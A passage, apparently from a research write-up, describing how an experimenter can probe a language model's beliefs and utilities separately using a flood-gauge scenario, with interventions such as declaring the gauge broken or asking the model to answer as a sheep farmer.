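| The probabilities change in ways that violate Bayes' rule | No, but the experimenter has to measure them after each piece of news |

The experimenter can then try to change the model's beliefs or its utilities separately. Telling the model that the gauge is broken should change what it does after the gauge reading, but not what it does when the prompt states the chance of a flood. Telling it that the cars are worthless wrecks should affect only the cars column. Telling it to answer as a sheep farmer may change its utilities, but should leave the matching chance for the gauge reading at 50% unless the model thinks a farmer would read the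 gauge differently.
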